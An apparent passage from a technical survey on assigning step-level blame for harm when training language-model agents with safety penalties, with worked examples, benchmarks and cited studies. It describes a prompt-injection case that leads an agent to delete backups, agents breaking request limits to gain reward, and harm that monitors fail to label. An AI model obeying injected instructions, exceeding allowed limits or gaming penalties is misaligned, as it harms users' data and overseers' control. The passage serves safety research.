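A trainer could also keep harmful episodes from earlier iterations, but their h belongs to an older policy. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the delete from 0.05 to 0.01, while the other two actions keep their proportions. If each action is still as dangerous as before, the correct new h is proportional to

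h_old(a|s, H) · π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

For the delete action, h falls from 0.81 to 0.44, so dividing it by the new π of 0.01 gives a ratio of 44. A trainer who divided the old h by the new π would get 81.

The correction is incomplete if the agent's later behaviour has also changed. In the disk-space episode, the assumption at step 6 causes harm only because the agent deletes the folder at step 38. Once the agent has learned to check before deleting, the assumption is nearly harmless, but the old episodes still count as evidence that it is harmful. To account for this, the weight must also include the change in probability of every later action.

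Such weights quickly become uneven. A common measure of how much usable data remains is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². Yang and colleagues use a related form to monitor their proposals. If one of 19 old harmful episodes has a weight of 2 and each of the others has 0.05, the effective sample size is about two. Schubert's finding that data from a different policy could make h worse is consistent with this, although his tasks were very small.

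A safer use of old harmful episodes is to rerun their tasks with the current policy. Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Training had fixed the known failures in one of their five agents, so rerunning the old tasks found none, even though the agent still failed on other tasks.

### Near misses

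Some dangerous behaviour does no damage, and a developer can get many more examples by treating these *near misses* as the outcome instead of harm. In the disk-space task, a near miss N could be any episode in which the agent deletes files that look irreplaceable without confirming that a second copy exists. If one user in five has no second copy, near misses are five times as common as harm.

For the decision in the three-action example, this gives 24 events instead of five. If 19 of them contain the delete, the 95 per cent interval for the delete's risk relative to the other actions runs from 26 to 250, compared with 7.5 to 3,700 with five events.

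The ratio for near misses is not always the ratio for harm. If every harmful episode is also a near miss, the two are related by

ratio for harm = ratio for near misses × P(H|N, s, a) / P(H|N, s)

They are equal when a near miss turns into harm equally often after every action. This condition holds here because the agent's actions don't affect whether the user has a second copy. It fails if an action makes near misses less dangerous. For example, an agent that copies the files to another disk before deleting them would still produce a near miss under this definition, so training would penalise a sensible precaution.

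The definition can also be too narrow. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition as a surrogate for a complex event. For example, a delete command could be the surrogate for an event in which an agent gains extra permissions and then destroys data. For their purposes, a surrogate that includes harmless cases mainly wastes samples, while one that misses some routes to harm can badly distort the estimate. Near misses need to be defined with similar care, because if the developer counted only wildcard deletes, an agent that removed the same files one by one would get no blame.

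*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* splits the path to a rare event into several stages. For example, a probability of 1 in 1,000 could be the product of three stages that each have a probability of 1 in 10. Each stage is then common enough to measure, if the trainer can start new samples from the previous one.

### Harm disappears as training succeeds

The calculation so far assumes that the harm rate stays constant over the run, which would mean that the penalty had no effect. If the rate instead starts at 1 in 100 and halves every 15 iterations, the run contains about 28 harmful episodes instead of 192, and 21 of them occur in the first 30 iterations. The last 50 iterations contain 0.25 on average, so most likely none. By then, the policy has changed a great deal, but the model of h still reflects what the agent used to do before harm occurred.

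The old h will assign some blame wrongly. Once the delete is gone, for example, it would still give the read-only check a ratio of about 0.31 instead of the correct 1.58. A new proposal for the current policy could supply fresh harmful episodes, but training one after every policy update would be slow. In an example from Yang and colleagues, training the proposal took 300 optimisation steps.

Seeing no harm is also weak evidence of safety. The last 50 iterations contain 6,400 episodes. If none is harmful, the harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,100 at 95 per cent confidence. Without harmful episodes, the safety penalty also stops affecting training. If risky shortcuts help the agent finish its task, the task reward can then make them more common again until harm returns.

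A developer can delay this by keeping the more dangerous environments until the end of training. If no simulated user has a second copy, harmful episodes increase fivefold, which offsets about 35 iterations of improvement at this pace.

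## Does a high ratio show that a step caused the harm?

A hindsight ratio of 16 for the wildcard delete means the delete is unusually common in harmful episodes. Deleting may cause the harm, or the agent may tend to delete in situations that are dangerous anyway. Similarly, patients on a strong drug may die more often because the sickest patients get it. A randomised trial solves this problem by assigning the drug at random.

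### Sampling as a randomised trial

Chance also decides what a language-model agent does, because each action is a random draw from the policy. The draw does not depend on anything outside the history, such as whether the user has a second copy of the files. If u stands for all such hidden facts at the moment of choice, the standard argument for randomised trials gives

P(H|s, a) = Σᵤ P(u|s, a) · P(H|s, a, u) = Σᵤ P(u|s) · P(H|s, a, u)

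The second step holds because the action carries no further information about u once we know the history. The right side is the harm probability that would result if the trainer forced action a in every episode with this history. So if h and π are both conditioned on exactly the input the policy had, differences in harm probability between actions are caused by the choice of action.

These effects depend on how the policy continues the episode, including any mistakes it makes. The ratio can detect them only if the policy's choice of action is partly random, because an action the policy always takes in a given situation has a ratio of 1.

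The agent samples each step at random as a whole, not each part independently. Suppose it writes "the cloud has a copy" in its reasoning and then runs the delete. This belief makes the delete more likely, but it may also make the agent careless for the rest of the episode. If a trainer compares only the commands, they will also blame the delete for the later carelessness. To isolate the command's effect, the trainer would have to treat the reasoning as part of the history, but the reasoning often determines the command, so little randomness remains.

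### Pooling unlike tasks

The argument fails when a trainer estimates h and π from episodes with different histories. Suppose that 10 per cent of an agent's tasks are risky and 90 per cent are mild. In risky tasks, the agent uses the shell (the command line) 90 per cent of the time, and harm follows in 5 per cent of episodes whatever it does. In mild tasks, it uses the shell 10 per cent of the time and harm never occurs. Ten thousand episodes then look like this:

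| Tasks | Episodes with shell | Of these, harmful | Episodes without shell | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 900 | 45 | 100 | 5 |
| Mild | 900 | 0 | 8,100 | 0 |
| All | 1,800 | 45 | 8,200 | 5 |

The shell appears in 90 per cent of harmful episodes and 18 per cent of all episodes, so its pooled ratio is 5. Within the risky tasks, it appears in 90 per cent of both harmful episodes and all episodes, so the ratio is 1. The mild tasks never end in harm, so every action in them has an advantage of zero. A trainer who relied on the pooled ratio would teach the agent to avoid the shell, but 50 episodes in 10,000 would still end in harm.

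In this example, dividing the pooled h by the policy's probability at the actual history would fix the error, but only because all the harm comes from risky tasks. If harm also followed in 0.1 per cent of mild episodes, again regardless of what the agent did, the pooled h for the shell would be 0.78. The shell's ratio would then be 0.86 in risky tasks and 7.8 in mild ones, although the correct value is 1 in both.

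A network trained to predict h makes this mistake whenever it misses the features of the history that separate risky tasks from mild ones. Hindsight Policy Optimization can make the same mistake because it compares steps across all histories at once.

### What the scorer knows

A scorer also mixes unlike situations when it is given less information than the policy had. Suppose some users warn at the start that their files have no other copy. With these users, the agent more often asks before deleting, and harm is also more likely because lost files can't be restored. If the trainer cuts the warning when shortening the transcript, asking looks dangerous, as the shell did, because it is more common where harm was already more likely.

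Using information from after the step causes the opposite problem. If the score for the assumption at step 6 takes into account that the agent deleted the folder at step 38, the harm depends only on whether a second copy exists. The assumption then gets a ratio of 1, because it affected the harm only through the deletion.

Facts that were already true before the step but hidden from the agent are less of a problem for training, but they can make the score for a single episode unfair. Suppose an agent can repair a database by restoring a snapshot, which does harm only in the 1 per cent of cases where the snapshot is corrupt, or by editing the data by hand, which does harm in 5 per cent of cases. It picks each option half the time. Given only the history, restoring has a ratio of 0.01/0.03 = 0.33 and is the better choice. If the scorer also takes into account that the snapshot was corrupt,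 the ratio is 1/0.525 = 1.9, which counts against the agent even though its decision was sound. Averaged over all episodes, the training update is still correct, because in the other episodes the snapshot is intact and only editing by hand does harm.

### Where an exact ratio and ordinary blame part ways

Even an exact ratio with a causal meaning can differ from how people would assign blame. In *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent reads. Suppose the agent looks up advice on a web page half the time, 1 per cent of pages contain a hidden instruction to delete the backups, and the agent obeys half of these instructions. No other harm can occur. Opening a page then raises the probability of harm from 0.0025 to 0.005, encountering a hidden instruction raises it to 0.5, and obeying raises it to 1. Opening the page and obeying the instruction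 each have a ratio of 2, although the agent had no reason to distrust the page before opening it.

If the agent always obeyed, the harm probability would reach 1 as soon as the instruction appeared, and obeying would have a ratio of 1. Most people would blame this agent more than one that obeys half the time.

Suppose an agent shortens the retention period of a backup, later deletes the backup by hand, and harm follows. Either mistake might have been enough to cause the harm, or the harm might have needed both. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Of Errors and Echoes* that the record of a single episode fits both explanations, even though correcting the first mistake would prevent the harm only if both were needed. The ratios come from many episodes, so they can be used to distinguish the two cases. The table assumes that the agent makes each mistake 10 per cent of the time, independently.

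| | Either mistake is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability at the start | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| After the first mistake | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of the first mistake | 5.3 | 10 |
| Ratio of the second mistake | 1 | 10 |

When either of two mistakes is enough to cause the harm, the second gets no blame because the first has already made the harm certain. This does little damage to training as long as some episodes contain only the second mistake, because its ratio in those episodes is 10.

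An early mistake that a later check usually catches has a high ratio but a small advantage. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that a second copy exists in 20 per cent of episodes, and a check before deletion catches the error 95 times in 100. The assumption raises the harm probability from 0.01 to 0.05, so its ratio is 5 and its advantage is −0.04. If the check instead misses only one error in 1,000, the ratio is still 5 but the advantage shrinks to −0.0008. Training then hardly discourages the assumption, so the agent will still make it if it later works without the check.

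Some steps only carry an earlier error forward. After the wrong assumption, the agent may add the folder to a list of things to delete. If it always does so, that step has a ratio of 1. If it does so half the time, and harm follows only when it does, the ratio is 2, even though the step only acts on the earlier assumption. Penalising the step reduces harm, but teaches the agent to list fewer folders instead of checking for copies.

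### ECHO

Diao and colleagues developed their method, ECHO (Error-Chain-Aware Optimization), for errors that spread in this way. It first decides which steps were responsible and only then divides the credit. In their example, a user wants item A and insists on paying by gift card. The agent's five steps illustrate the labels:

1. It selects item B. This is a *new error*, because the request was visible.
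2. It checks the stock of item B before anything has revealed the mix-up. This is an *inherited consequence*.
3. It keeps using item B after a tool reply has shown the mismatch. This is a *missed correction*.
4. It switches back to item A, a *successful correction*.
5. It pays by credit card, which is another new error.

The judge is a language model with fixed parameters. It first reads the full episode and proposes which steps were errors or repairs and how the errors spread. It then judges up to eight steps in separate requests, using only what the agent could see at the time. Usually six come from the proposals and two are spot checks. The later part of the episode therefore cannot affect the verdict on a step, though it still affects which steps the judge examines and how much weight they get. ECHO limits the influence of a poor judge by ignoring any kind of verdict whose error rate,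 measured against human annotations, might exceed 10 per cent.

ECHO counts the penalty for buying the wrong item once and splits it equally between steps 1 and 3. Diao and colleagues describe the equal split as a neutral convention, because one episode cannot show how much each decision contributed. Step 2 gets no penalty of its own. Step 4 earns a reward of at most half the penalty assigned to the error it repairs, so that the agent cannot profit from making mistakes and fixing them. Even with this limit, rewarding a repair can make the error more common, as Diao and colleagues show by constructing a case in which the error and its repair depend on the same parameter. ECHO adds the resulting corrections to an ordinary group-relative advantage based on the final reward.

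They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 92 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. At both sizes, ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks. With the 8B model, it reached 40.6 per cent on τ²-Bench, against 26.4 for the untrained model and 40.2 for the best competitor, Simia-RL. The competitors used other training data, so a comparison of reward rules within ECHO's own setup is more informative:

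| Training signal (8B model) | ECHO's lead on τ²-Bench (points) | ECHO's lead on BFCL-v3 multi-turn (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Best simple rule for penalising errors | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Among the simple rules, penalising the first error worked best on τ²-Bench, and penalising all errors worked best on BFCL-v3, a test of function calling. Most of the gain on τ²-Bench therefore came from having a judge mark errors at all. Diao and colleagues also removed four components one at a time and found that judging steps from the agent's own view mattered most, which supports conditioning on exactly what the policy observed.

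ECHO and the hindsight ratio would treat the disk-space episode differently. If the agent could have checked the cloud account and had reason to, ECHO's judge might call the assumption at step 6 a new error. If nothing afterwards showed that the second copy was missing, the deletion at step 38 would count as an inherited consequence and get no penalty of its own, whereas under the hindsight ratio it would get much of the blame. ECHO also penalises a confirmed error that the agent later repairs, so training would still discourage the assumption even if a later check reliably caught it. But ECHO's experiments measured task performance, not harm, and the method depends on the judge picking the right steps.

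### Can language models find the decisive step?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. They call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they label the earliest such error. Under their definition, the actions that follow are corrected too, whereas the hindsight ratio reflects an agent that continues to make its usual mistakes. So an early error can be decisive and still have a ratio near 1 if the agent would probably have repeated it.

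The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the highest accuracy for identifying the responsible step was 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods tested.

Newer models and methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passes from step to step, then picks the decisive error. The paper compares this method with seven others on three 2026 models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the range across the three models for DeFA and the three methods from 2025. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark in which researchers inserted an error into each run.

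| Method | Who&When, exact step (%) | Who&When, within three steps (%) | Who&When Pro, exact step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 14.7–17.9 | 60.9–72.8 | 68.3–71.7 |
| Judge one step at a time | 22.3–27.2 | 59.2–60.9 | 66.0–71.7 |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 31.5–37.5 | 60.9–64.7 | 64.3–70.3 |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7 | 69.0–71.7 | 76.3–80.3 |

Better models alone have not solved the problem, since models that read the whole log at once still find the decisive step in fewer than one in five Who&When logs. The figures for "within three steps" overstate performance, because about two thirds of these logs have at most ten steps. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged one step at a time, and its accuracy was 32 per cent on the short, automatically generated logs and 19 per cent on the longer ones from a hand-built system. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) added tests on 1,140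 failures with an average of 156 steps. Across that set and Who&When, its method beat the best of ten others by only 1.8 to 3.3 points, though it used far fewer tokens.

The high scores on Who&When Pro may not show that a method can identify causes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that looks at the words of each step separately, so it cannot check a step against the rest of the run. On one of the benchmark's agent systems, it found the inserted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 per cent. The inserted errors evidently differ in wording from normal steps. On another benchmark, a classifier of this kind found 65.7 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because methods already score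 close to the maximum on them, but those scores are weak evidence that the methods would work on natural failures. A developer who trains a judge by inserting harmful steps into normal episodes could likewise end up with one that detects the wording of inserted steps and misses natural harm.

Even people are often unsure which step caused a failure. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. *DoVer* (2025) describes a run with four separate attempts at the task, in which different attempts contain their own errors and no single step explains the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure. Its annotators excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where things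 first went wrong from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 40 of its 95 failed runs, a decision was the first thing to go wrong.

In a 40-step episode, an equal split puts 2.5 per cent of the penalty on each step. A judge that is right half the time still puts far more than that on the decisive step, on average. However, the errors of an equal split cancel over many episodes, while a judge that regularly penalises the same kind of harmless step trains the agent to avoid it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can never distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. It cites a study of 150 runs, where failures to verify results were also frequent in the successful ones.

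### Rerunning from the step

The direct check is to go back and do something else:

1. Restore the history and the environment as they were just before the step.
2. Insert the original action, let the policy continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
3. Do the same with another action.
4. Compare the share of harmful episodes.

This estimates P(H|s, a) for both actions without a model of h. It also works for actions the agent never takes, so it can detect harm from an action the agent always takes, for which the hindsight ratio is 1.

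*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three corrected versions, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The method repaired 42.7 per cent of 1,299 failed runs. However, it actually reran the corrected runs only on the programming benchmark. On the other three, it predicted the outcome, which brings back the uncertainty that a rerun is meant to remove.

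The language model also has access to information about the failure when it writes the corrections, so a correction may succeed because it gives the agent information it lacked. To guard against this, annotators in *TrajAudit* (2026) write the replacement step without looking at the known solution, and the agent then continues from there. The paper treats a success as evidence that the original step lies on a causal path to the failure, not that it was the only cause.

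One successful rerun can also be luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed episodes without any correction repaired 6.9 per cent of them. At that rate, about 19 per cent of irrelevant steps would pass a test that allows three tries. The problem is much worse when harm is rare. If harm follows the assumption at step 6 in 10 per cent of continuations, nine out of ten reruns end harmlessly with the assumption left in place. Step 2 therefore repeats the original action as a control. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the same kind of control in ReplayRCA and calls it a placebo.

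The number of reruns needed depends on how rare the harm is. The table shows how many it takes to detect a difference four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Reruns per action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 20% | 40 | 80 |
| 2% and 10% | 140 | 280 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 2,280 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 | 23,400 |

For rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the calculation is roughly

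n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.02 · 0.98 + 0.04 · 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the required success rate, and the final 0.02 is the difference between the two rates.

If the developer restores the environment exactly as it was before an actual accident, the user has no second copy in any of the reruns. The reruns then show whether the step caused this particular loss. To find out whether the step was a bad choice given what the agent knew, the developer has to vary the hidden facts as they vary among real users with the same history. If one user in five has no second copy, as in the earlier example, rates of 2 and 4 per cent across those users become 10 and 20 per cent in the exact restoration, and about 200 reruns per action are enough to tell them apart.

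Testing all 40 steps of an episode at rates of 2 and 4 per cent would take 91,200 reruns, nearly five times as many episodes as the training run in the earlier calculation. Testing only the three steps with the highest hindsight ratios would take 6,840. This shortlist will miss actions that the agent always takes, so the developer should add any of those that are irreversible.

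## Does hindsight credit make a safety penalty work better in training?

Nobody appears to have tested this. Two searches of recent preprints on 5 December 2026 found no study that applies hindsight ratios to safety penalties for language-model agents. Tan and colleagues rewarded their agents only for task success, as did Chakrabarti and Indurthi. The GraphHCA and TreeHCA papers did the same. The nearest evidence comes from studies of penalties on whole episodes, step-level costs in simulated robots, and credit for mistakes other than harm.

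### Adding a harm term to the task reward

A penalty for harm alone would favour an agent that does nothing. The usual way to combine safety with usefulness is a constrained objective:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_H(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected task reward, J_H is the probability that an episode is labelled harmful, and d is a limit the developer chooses, such as 0.01. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective with a weight λ, called the *multiplier*:

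L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_H(π) − d)

The trainer improves the policy for the current λ and then adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (observed harm rate − d))

where η is a step size. With a limit of 1 per cent, an observed rate of 3 per cent and η = 5, λ rises by 0.1. Once the observed rate is below the limit, λ falls again.

A fixed λ is simpler, but it has to be large when harm is rare. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and the chance of harm by 0.2 points. If success earns 1, the penalty outweighs the gain only when λ is above 0.05/0.002 = 25. An adjustable λ can reach this value without the developer knowing it. But if the limit is 1 harmful episode in 1,000 and the agent is exactly at it, 88 per cent of 128-episode iterations contain no harm. λ then falls a little in most iterations and jumps in the others, so the trainer should average the harm rate over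 many iterations.

GRPO adds a complication, because it standardises rewards within each group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the order of operations matters. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the task reward and then standardises the result, the effective weight of the harm term is λ · σ_H/σ_S. Here σ_H is the group's standard deviation for the harm label and σ_S the one for the combined reward. Changing λ changes σ_S, which also alters the weight of the task reward. They therefore standardise the two signals separately and combine them afterwards:

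A = Z_R − λ · Z_H

where Z_R is the standardised task reward and Z_H the standardised harm label.

The earlier group of eight episodes shows the difference. Four episodes succeed, three fail harmlessly, and one ends in harm without completing the task.

| Episode | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (one) | −3.65 | −27.46 |
| Harmless, task failed (three) | −0.62 | +2.78 |
| Harmless, task done (four) | +1.38 | +4.78 |

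The gap between success and harmless failure is 2 in both columns. When the trainer combined the rewards first, a tenfold penalty shrank this gap from 1.44 to 0.29.

Girgis and colleagues tested both versions on a driving benchmark with a 3B model. With separate standardisation, the car stayed within the drivable area in 92.8 per cent of ordinary scenes, compared with 88.7 per cent for the combined version, but scored lower for progress along the route (0.80 against 0.87). GRPO with separate standardisation but fixed, equal weights and no limits scored 0.95 for progress, but the car stayed within the drivable area in only 66.1 per cent of scenes. The researchers acknowledge that separate standardisation does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective, so λ is not the exact weight of harm relative to reward.

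### Sharing out a penalty or adding to it

In these methods, every step of an episode still gets the same harm term. Hindsight credit would replace it with a separate value for each step. In a five-step version of the disk-space episode, the agent assumes 20 per cent of the time that a second copy exists. When it does, it deletes the backup folder half the time. One user in five has no second copy, and harm occurs only when the agent deletes such a user's folder. The probability of harm is therefore 0.02 at the start, 0.10 after the assumption and 0.20 after the delete command.

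The table shows four ways to penalise an episode that ended in harm. In the fifth column, each step gets an equal share of −1, and a judge adds −0.5 for each step it flags as dangerous. The last column uses the return-conditioned credit, 1/ρ − 1.

| Step | Hindsight ratio ρ | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to hindsight credit | Equal shares plus added penalties | Exact hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
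| List folders | 1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Assume a second copy exists | 5 | −0.20 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −0.80 |
| Empty caches | 1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Delete the folder | 2 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Report to the user | 1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Total | | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.30 |

When the penalties for each step are added up, the total depends on how the agent divides its work into steps. If it deletes the folder's contents with three commands and the judge flags each one, the total penalty grows from −2 to −3, although the damage is the same. If it puts the assumption and the deletion into a single step, the penalty shrinks to −1.5. Training could therefore favour large, complicated commands, which are harder to review.

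A fixed total avoids this, but equal shares shrink as the episode gets longer. The delete command would get −0.20 in a five-step episode and −0.025 in a 40-step one, so an agent could dilute the penalty by continuing to work. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train a computer-use agent on ordinary tasks and divide each episode's advantage equally among its steps to stop long episodes from dominating the update. Shares based on hindsight credit largely avoid the dilution, because extra steps that don't affect harm take no share.

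The exact credits are correct on average but do not add up to a fixed total. Scaling them to add up to −1 would make the blame for the assumption depend on what else went wrong in the episode. The main benefit of scaling would be to limit the damage from an extreme ratio.

Dividing a penalty among steps also requires an episode that caused harm, whereas a step penalty can apply to a dangerous action that happened to do no damage. *My FAULT* (2026), which concerns task failures, uses a model's diagnosis of its own errors to set step penalties, and applies them even in successful episodes.

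The shares should serve directly as advantages, however the trainer calculates them. If the trainer instead enters them as rewards and gives each step the sum of all later rewards, the hindsight shares become −1, −1, −0.38, −0.38 and 0, which penalizes the folder listing for everything that followed it.

Ordinary standardisation would cause another error. The exact credits in the table have a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would give each of the three irrelevant steps +0.78, so the agent would be rewarded for its closing message after destroying the backup. It is safer to divide by a typical size without subtracting the mean:

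Aₜ = Z_R + λ · cₜ/σ_c

where cₜ is the hindsight credit of step t and σ_c is the typical size of the credits in recent harmful episodes. An irrelevant step then gets only the task term.

### TRACER as a design for penalties

*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) combines equal shares with a learned estimate of each decision's effect. It penalizes lost context rather than harm. The method is used with a data-analysis agent whose tool outputs can fill its context. A small separate policy decides how much of each output to keep, while the agent stays fixed. If the policy cuts something the agent needs later, the agent has to repeat a tool call, and the penalty P grows with the number of extra calls.

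When the policy shortens k tool outputs, the decision about output i gets the weight

α · A − P/k + β · cᵢ

A is the advantage of the whole session, and α is its weight. The term −P/k is an equal share of the penalty. The learned credit cᵢ is the value of the tokens saved minus the predicted extra cost of the cut. An outcome model predicts that cost by comparing the actual decision with keeping output i in full, with all other decisions unchanged.

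β starts at 0, so the policy learns from equal shares while the outcome model has too little data. After 20 episodes, β rises to 1 over the next ten, and the trainer refits the outcome model every five episodes. The equal shares remain throughout, so the penalty still has an effect if the outcome model fails.

Lin and colleagues compared this with the same policy trained on uniform credit. They used three ways of shortening text and five training runs for each.

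| How outputs are shortened | Task success, uniform credit (%) | Task success, TRACER (%) | Rate of extra calls, uniform credit | Rate of extra calls, TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the end | 74.8 | 77.0 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Summarising | 76.2 | 81.0 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Dropping less informative clauses | 71.5 | 75.0 | 0.028 | 0.025 |

They also replayed the agent from saved points, once with the output as the policy had cut it and once with the full output. The predicted and measured consequences had a rank correlation of 0.66 and agreed in direction in 84 per cent of cases. This is useful evidence that uneven credit can improve on a uniform penalty, because the ablation changes only the credit and the replays check that credit. But lost backups, unlike extra tool calls, are uncommon and harmful to reproduce.

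A harm version needs a reference action in place of keeping the whole output. Suppose the reference is asking the user, which carries no risk, and the outcome model correctly predicts a harm probability of 0.20 after the delete command. With β = 1 and the session advantage left out, the delete gets −0.20 − 0.20 = −0.40 in the harmful five-step episode and −0.20 in a harmless one. Emptying caches gets −0.20 in the harmful episode and 0 in the harmless one. The learned part therefore provides a signal even when no harm occurs, but that signal comes from a harm critic. With return-conditioned hindsight credit instead, this part would be 0 in harmless episodes.

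The schedule for raising β would also have to change, because at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the first 20 episodes have only a 2 per cent chance of including a harmful one. A developer should raise β only after a set number of harmful episodes and once the model's predictions match measured outcomes. Lin and colleagues note that their combined update is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient of their objective, and a version for harm would have the same limitation.

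### The nearest safety experiments

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a safety penalty without step-level credit. In one group of tasks, an agent completes computing jobs with a limited allowance of external requests. It can get more real work done by exceeding the allowance, but it can reach the basic goal within the rules. A program checks the full record of tool use and subtracts 1 from the reward if it finds any violation. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, with and without this penalty, and tested each model on 48 attempts with the restricted allowance and 48 with a larger one.

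| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, restricted allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed without violation, restricted allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work (0 to 1), restricted allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work (0 to 1), larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

After training on the task reward alone, the agent did more work under the restricted allowance, largely by breaking it. Adding the penalty removed most violations, and the agent still did slightly more work than before training. The effect carried over to 32 new tasks in which the rules for approving a release changed during the task. With the penalty, 89.1 per cent of attempts at these tasks succeeded without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent after training on the task reward alone. Both models completed all the work. When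 Shen added the penalty only after a model had learned to violate the rules, the penalty only partly removed the behaviour.

A uniform penalty can therefore work well, and hindsight credit would have to improve on it. But violations were common in this experiment. At the initial violation rate of 27.1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight episodes would contain both violating and compliant ones, so GRPO could compare the two. If harm occurred in 1 of 1,000 episodes, fewer than 1 per cent of groups would contain both.

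Other work on agent safety also uses training signals that cover whole episodes. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares complete episodes and can prefer an early refusal to a late abort. This preference gives the agent some information about timing without a score for each step. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to execute a request, refuse it or verify it first.

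Kang and colleagues report harm and task success together, but they used only ordinary tasks in reinforcement learning. The agent had already learned about safety from demonstrations, which included refusals and examples of avoiding a hazard while finishing the task. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate on the OSWorld benchmark from 49.7 to 54.2 per cent, while the share of attacks it avoided on a separate safety benchmark fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. The agent kept most of the safety it had learned, but the experiment doesn't show what a safety penalty would have added.

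Classical safe reinforcement learning comes closer to the credit problem. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, train simulated robots when the only safety information is a verdict on an episode or on part of it. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect episodes and label some of them as acceptable or in violation.
2. Train a network that gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred so far.
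3. Use the negative logarithm of each factor as the cost of that step. If a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, its factor is 1/3 and its cost is ln 3 = 1.10.
4. Train the policy with PPO and an adjustable multiplier that limits the average total cost. To make at least 90 per cent of episodes acceptable, the limit is −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
5. Label new episodes, especially those where the network is uncertain, and repeat.

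The main results cover eight tasks with a true cost limit of 25, which TraCeS was not given. TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit on all eight tasks, a simpler estimator with the same information did so on three, and PPO with access to the true costs did so on five. The next table shows results for four of the tasks, with costs in brackets after the rewards.

| Task | TraCeS | Simpler estimator | PPO with true costs |
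|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 15.2 (11.9) | 15.3 (44.0) | 16.2 (28.3) |
| Ant | 2,885 (19.5) | 3,097 (20.3) | 3,313 (14.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 (22.4) | 2,624 (99.7) | 3,008 (2.1) |
| Walker2d | 2,211 (24.1) | 2,491 (16.7) | 2,682 (10.3) |

TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task, and the simpler estimator used 6,000 or 12,000. TraCeS's better compliance often came with a lower reward, as it earned less than the simpler estimator on six of the eight tasks. No method in this comparison applied the verdict as a single penalty at the end of the episode, so the results don't show how much dividing it into steps contributed.

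TraCeS also estimates something different from a hindsight ratio, because its network predicts whether a violation has happened by a given step, not whether one will happen later. In the experiments, the costs usually peaked close to when the robot crossed the limit. For the disk-space agent, such costs would probably fall on the deletion rather than the earlier assumption. The factors also cannot exceed 1, so a check that lowers the risk never gets positive credit.

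### Harm that the label misses

The trainer can condition only on the harm label, not on harm itself. Suppose an agent uses two actions equally often, and each causes harm 20 per cent of the time. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the harm from one and 10 per cent from the other.

| Action | Harmful | Labelled harmful | True ratio | Ratio from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm usually detected | 20% | 18% | 1 | 1.8 |
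| Harm usually concealed | 20% | 2% | 1 | 0.2 |

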